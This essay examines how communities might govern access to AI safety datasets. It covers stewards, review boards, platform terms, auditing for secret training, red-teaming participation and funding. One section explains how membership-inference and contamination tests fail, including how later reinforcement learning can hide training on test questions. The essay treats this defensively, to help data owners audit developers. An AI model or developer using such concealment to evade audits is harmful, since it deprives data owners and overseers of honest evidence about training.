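Trusts and cooperatives differ mainly in whom they serve. Trustees hold the contributors' copyright and contractual rights and have a legal duty to act for named beneficiaries. These can include residents who never wrote a prompt. A cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each and can replace the board. If only contributors can join, other residents of the valley have no vote, so a trust may suit the valley better.

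Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that hosts the Palula recordings, leaves decisions about access and reuse to whoever uploads a dataset. In May 2026 the Mozilla Foundation announced a feature that lets uploaders review each applicant before any download. At the time, more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the platform reviews every organisation and dataset before accepting it.

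Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit "toxic, hateful or harassing content" unless Mozilla approves an exception in writing, which a safety dataset would need. To request one, the provider has to describe the data, the consents it obtained and its safeguards, and Mozilla may refuse or add conditions. Providers also give the platform an exclusive licence to host their data unless they opt out. A provider that wants to keep sending its data to developers directly should opt out.

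### What PLACES releases and what it holds back

For PLACES, Rastogi and colleagues removed personal identifiers and published the prompts and annotations, but people who want the images need the team's approval. The team says this arrangement limits misuse while supporting reproducibility and further research, and describes it as standard practice in AI evaluations.

The access restriction therefore covers what the image generators produced, while the students' own writing is public. This makes sense for hateful pictures, which a troll could post without any effort, but it does less to protect the knowledge behind them. A stranger can learn something about how to offend the Ga from a prompt about Ga fishermen with a note that fishing on a Tuesday breaks a taboo. In the white broom record, the dangerous part is the explanation, not the response. If the valley copied the PLACES arrangement,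 it would restrict the response and leave the explanation public.

Whoever controls access to the images also controls evidence about the models. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully reproduce their results, because these depend on the models and safety filters in use at the time. Once a company changes or retires a generator, the saved images may be the only evidence of what it produced. Ten of the 16 authors work for Google, which made three of the seven models, so a researcher who wants to criticise Google's generators has to ask a team of mostly Google employees for access. There is no evidence that the team has refused anyone for a bad reason.

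As the team describes its governance of the dataset, the students and universities have no part in these decisions. A modest improvement would be to let a reviewer from each university vote on requests for images from its region. Someone in Kano is more likely than someone in New York to see how a picture could cause trouble in Kano. University staff are not the community either, but they would be closer to it.

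### A request to train a filter

Suppose a steward holds the valley's 500 records and a board of five residents makes binding decisions about them. A Californian developer asks for the whole file to train a safety filter.

The steward's coordinator first checks that the company exists and that the applicant works there. The form should state the product, who will see the records, where the company will store them, and whether it will use them to generate new prompts. The coordinator also removes the work of contributors who did not agree to its use in training. If they wrote 60 of 500 records, the board considers the other 440.

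The board has to decide whether people in the valley would gain enough to justify the risk. It might ask whether anyone nearby uses the product, whether the filter could block ordinary conversations about funerals, and what the company did about failures people had already reported. It could approve the request, refuse it with reasons, or approve only part of it, perhaps leaving out 40 records about mourning ceremonies.

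If the board approves the request, it could require the company to:

- train one named filter and keep the records away from its chatbot
- store the file on one server that only six named employees can open
- log every training run and the version of the file it used
- test the filter on harmless sentences supplied by the board and report the results
- let an independent auditor inspect the server and the logs
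- delete the file after a year
- pay a $5,000 deposit, which it loses if the auditor finds a breach

A stricter arrangement would keep the file under the valley's control. The developer would send its untrained filter to the steward, which would train it on its own computers and send it back. This is realistic for a small filter, although some companies would not want to hand one over. Someone could still test the finished filter to find out which plants it flags, but nobody at the company could copy the explanations.

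Under an arrangement like that for the PLACES images, the researchers alone would decide on the same request. A cooperative could put a disputed request to a vote of its members. On Mozilla Data Collective, the association would receive the request directly and have to write its own conditions.

Suppose the auditor discovers that an employee gave the file to the chatbot team. The steward should stop further access, keep the deposit, demand the deletion of every copy and warn the people of the valley. It should also ask which models were trained on the records. Deleting the file does not change those models, so the contract needs to specify whether the company must retrain or withdraw them.

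A platform would offer less help. Under Mozilla Data Collective's terms for downloaders, someone who breaks a dataset's licence can lose their account and may then have to delete their copies. But the provider terms make the provider responsible for enforcement. Mozilla may monitor users but has no duty to, and the provider can seek a remedy only from the user. The provider must also cover Mozilla's losses if a dispute between the provider and a user leads to a claim against Mozilla. A large university could manage under these terms, but a valley association without a lawyer might be able to do little more than send the user a written complaint.

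### What an auditor can detect after training

The developer might also secretly train a model on the records. Auditors usually check for this with membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The auditor gives the model the record and measures, for example, how well it predicts the text. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the model trained on the record.

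The threshold always allows some mistakes. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen records will flag about five of the valley's 500, even if the model never trained on any of them. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), the strongest tests rely on training extra models for comparison, which an auditor examining a single deployed model cannot do.

Membership tests are particularly weak for ordinary text that appeared only once in a model's training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added 4,000 everyday conversations to a model's training data, once each, and standard membership tests found no meaningful signal. An explanation of white broom would probably be equally hard to detect if the developer used it once in a very large training run, though a small filter trained many times on the same 440 records might show clearer traces.

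A test can also come back positive when the model never trained on the contributor's record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that standard tests confuse a record with others like it, and concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof of a licensing claim. The model may have learned about the broom from a user's complaint that resembled the contributor's explanation.

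Developers can also hide evidence that a model was trained on test questions, even unintentionally. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that early training on test questions was detectable, but that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could conceal it. Training advanced reasoning models on test questions with worked-out reasoning left barely any evidence that existing methods could detect.

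Recitation is much better evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which lack the extra training that turns them into chatbots. It counted a test item as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. DeepSeek's model leaked 9.1% (about 15) of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and Tencent's leaked 6.7% (about 11). When the researchers asked Baidu's model for problem 66, it solved that problem and then recited problems 67 to 70.

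HumanEval has been on the web for years, so a model can recite it without anyone having done anything wrong. The valley's explanations were never public, so if a chatbot recited one word for word, someone's copy must have reached its training data. A model that recites nothing may still have trained on the records. For example, a filter that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot recite anything in normal use, whatever it was trained on.

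Organisers can get stronger evidence that a model was trained on their data if they prepare the data before releasing it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hiding small markers in a document and later testing whether a model responds to them. The owner designs the markers and can therefore control the rate of false accusations. The paper's estimates of how well the markers work come from earlier research on membership inference, so organisers should test the markers before relying on them in court.

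The valley's association could run a simpler test. For each of the 500 records, it would write two versions of the explanation with the same meaning, toss a coin to choose which one to release, and keep the other secret. An auditor would later check which version a suspect model assigns a higher probability. For a model trained on neither version, this should be the released one about 250 times, and the probability of it being the released one 290 or more times by luck is about 1 in 5,000. General knowledge about the broom would not bias the test, because the coin toss was equally likely to release either version.

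This test uses the whole dataset, so many weak signals can add up. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes recent work that similarly strengthens detection by testing related texts together. But the auditor needs the model's internal scores, which many companies do not provide. The test would probably also miss a model trained only on paraphrases, and it cannot identify who leaked the file unless each developer received its own set of wordings.

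An auditor of a closed model can sometimes show that a dataset was probably in the training data, but can rarely show this for one ordinary record and can never prove from the model alone that a record was absent. Access to training logs would be more useful than any test of the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that prevention works better than detection, since most detection methods need either the training data or fragile assumptions about what models memorise. A dishonest company could leave a training run out of its logs, but lying to an auditor is riskier than staying silent.

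### Why restrict access, and why open it?

How safety data should be restricted depends on the reason for restricting it. People who fear misuse should keep the explanations from strangers but can share them with trustworthy developers. People who worry that developers will train on test questions need to keep those questions from developers, even if strangers could do no harm with them. Community authority does not determine how much data to release. A council could publish everything and still satisfy the CARE principle of authority to control, because the council made the decision.

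Test leaks have become harder to prevent because an AI agent can now look up answers on the web during a test. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends private test sets, encrypted files and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that help developers find a dataset and exclude it from training. A canary string keeps a careful developer from training on the questions by accident, but it does not stop a developer who wants to cheat.

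The valley needs developers to learn from its records, so it cannot hide all of them. It could offer 400 for training and keep 100 for grading. Both explanations of the white broom should go into the same group. Otherwise, a filter could be trained on one and then pass a test based on the other.

There are also good reasons for openness. Other researchers need the data to repeat an analysis, and they may find mistakes in the labels, which experts and annotators in Singapore often disagreed on. A developer that controls who sees its product's failures can also make the product look safer than it is.

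Open data could protect speakers of neglected languages sooner. Rastogi and colleagues compared prompts that mixed languages with English translations of the same prompts. Of the mixed prompts whose translations the ShieldGemma filter labelled unsafe, it labelled about 39% safe. For Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, the figure was about 25%. The ShieldGemma mismatches made up only 2.13% of all the prompts, but they suggest that people who mix Hausa or Hindi with English get weaker protection. Because the prompts are public, any developer can now use them to fix this without waiting for permission.

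### Is safety data a public good?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Safety data meets the first condition, because a thousand developers can repair their chatbots with the same 500 records. Charging for the records or delaying access to them therefore wastes much of their value. Those most harmed by the delay may have had no say in it. For example, a child in the next valley, where people also use white broom, could be harmed by a chatbot whose developer never got through the application process.

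Access restrictions also tend to favour companies with lawyers over a student in Accra, who may give up on getting the data. Aviation offers an attractive alternative, in which investigators publish accident reports so that every airline can learn from one crash. On this view, a community that has found a dangerous failure should not be able to keep other people exposed to it by withholding its findings.

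This is a strong argument, and I would not want an organiser to dismiss it by pointing to the community's rights.

But it doesn't account for the harm that extra readers could do. An accident report rarely helps anyone crash a plane, whereas each new copy of the valley's explanations slightly raises the chance that a hostile person will find them. A few hundred families bear that risk for benefits shared by all users.

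If safety data benefits everyone, that is also a better argument for public funding than for free release. It gives the public a reason to pay contributors and reviewers rather than expect contributors to work for nothing. Governments pay for clean water because everyone needs it, and they still control access to reservoirs.

A steward can often give people the protection they need without sharing the data. It could run a testing service that gives any developer who submits a model a score and a general description of the model's failures. It could also train a filter and let small developers use it for free. Both would help protect the student in Accra without publishing any explanations, although outsiders would have to trust the steward's labels unless it let some independent researchers inspect them.

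The public-good argument is most convincing for failures that contain little local knowledge, such as the general attacks that make up much of the African benchmark. It is least convincing for unwritten customs, because publishing them creates a new danger. An organiser with both kinds of record should release them separately.

### Participation without power

A community can supply all the records in a dataset and still have no say over it. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examined this problem in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that such events limit the public to evaluating systems that companies have already built, and give people no direct way to shape systems still in development.

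One report describes most red teaming of generative AI as four steps. Organisers gather a group of people, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the evidence to reduce failures. Participants do most of their work in the third step. Organisers and developers usually control the other three, including the choice of what to fix. The report asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

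A prompt contributed by the public can help a developer improve its product, and it can also help people hold the developer to account. For example, a report that a chatbot recommends funeral flowers for a baby's room might lead the company to fix the chatbot, or it might start a public argument about whether the company should sell it in that community at all. Developers clearly have much more interest in the fix than in the argument, so accountability is unlikely unless somebody plans for it.

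Critics add that participation can make matters worse by lending a company legitimacy. After a weekend workshop, the company can advertise that it tested its model "with communities", even if it ignored most of what they found. People who object later may hear that their own neighbours helped make the product safe. A review board that the organiser appoints, and that never refuses a request, could lend the same legitimacy.

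Participation without formal power can still be worthwhile. Tattle's experts, for example, changed the definition of an unsafe response even though they had no veto. Singh and colleagues found that public events help people learn to use AI models while staying alert to their failures.

The criticism is fair when an organiser claims to have shared power but has only collected advice. A simple check is whether the community can stop something the organiser wants to do. The valley's board has some power because it can refuse a training request. The PLACES students could influence the harm categories, but the published arrangements give them no way to block a release of images. Boards should also publish how many requests they approve and refuse, and why, so that residents can judge their work.

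### Who pays for the reviewers

Suppose the valley's board handles 12 requests a year, and each of its five members spends four hours on each request. At $5 an hour, that costs $1,200. A half-time coordinator might cost $6,000, secure storage $1,000, and a lawyer and occasional audits $4,000, which brings the total to $12,200 a year. These figures are invented, but they show how hard it could be to fund the board, since the 1% revenue share in the earlier example would bring in only $1,000.

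Ten communities could share a steward and keep separate boards. If they needed a full-time coordinator, the shared costs would be $17,000, or $1,700 per community. The cost of its own board would bring each community's total to $2,900. After the $1,000 from the developer, a fee of about $160 per request would cover the rest. The steward should charge this fee for every application, because charging only for approved ones would reward the board for approving requests. The steward could exempt students and small nonprofits.

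Staffing the board with volunteers to save money would be a mistake, because only people with spare time could serve, and members would leave when work or family became demanding.

Real platforms cost far more to set up. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million to Mozilla Data Collective and had spent $5 million by May 2026, or roughly $8,300 for each dataset then on the platform. Under the payment system announced that month, uploaders keep the whole licence fee and downloaders pay the platform an extra 5%. Priced datasets followed on 30 July, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* (2026). The platform would need $100 million in licence sales for its 5% fee to cover the $5 million already spent, so it will probably depend on grants for some time.

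Funders may expect influence over the steward. A developer could threaten to withdraw its funding if the steward refuses a request, and a foundation could lose interest after three years. Several funders are safer than one, and none of them should choose the board's members. The steward should also keep enough money in reserve to close down properly. It would need to transfer the file to a successor that the community accepts, or delete it, and tell approved users whom to contact about the conditions that still bind them.
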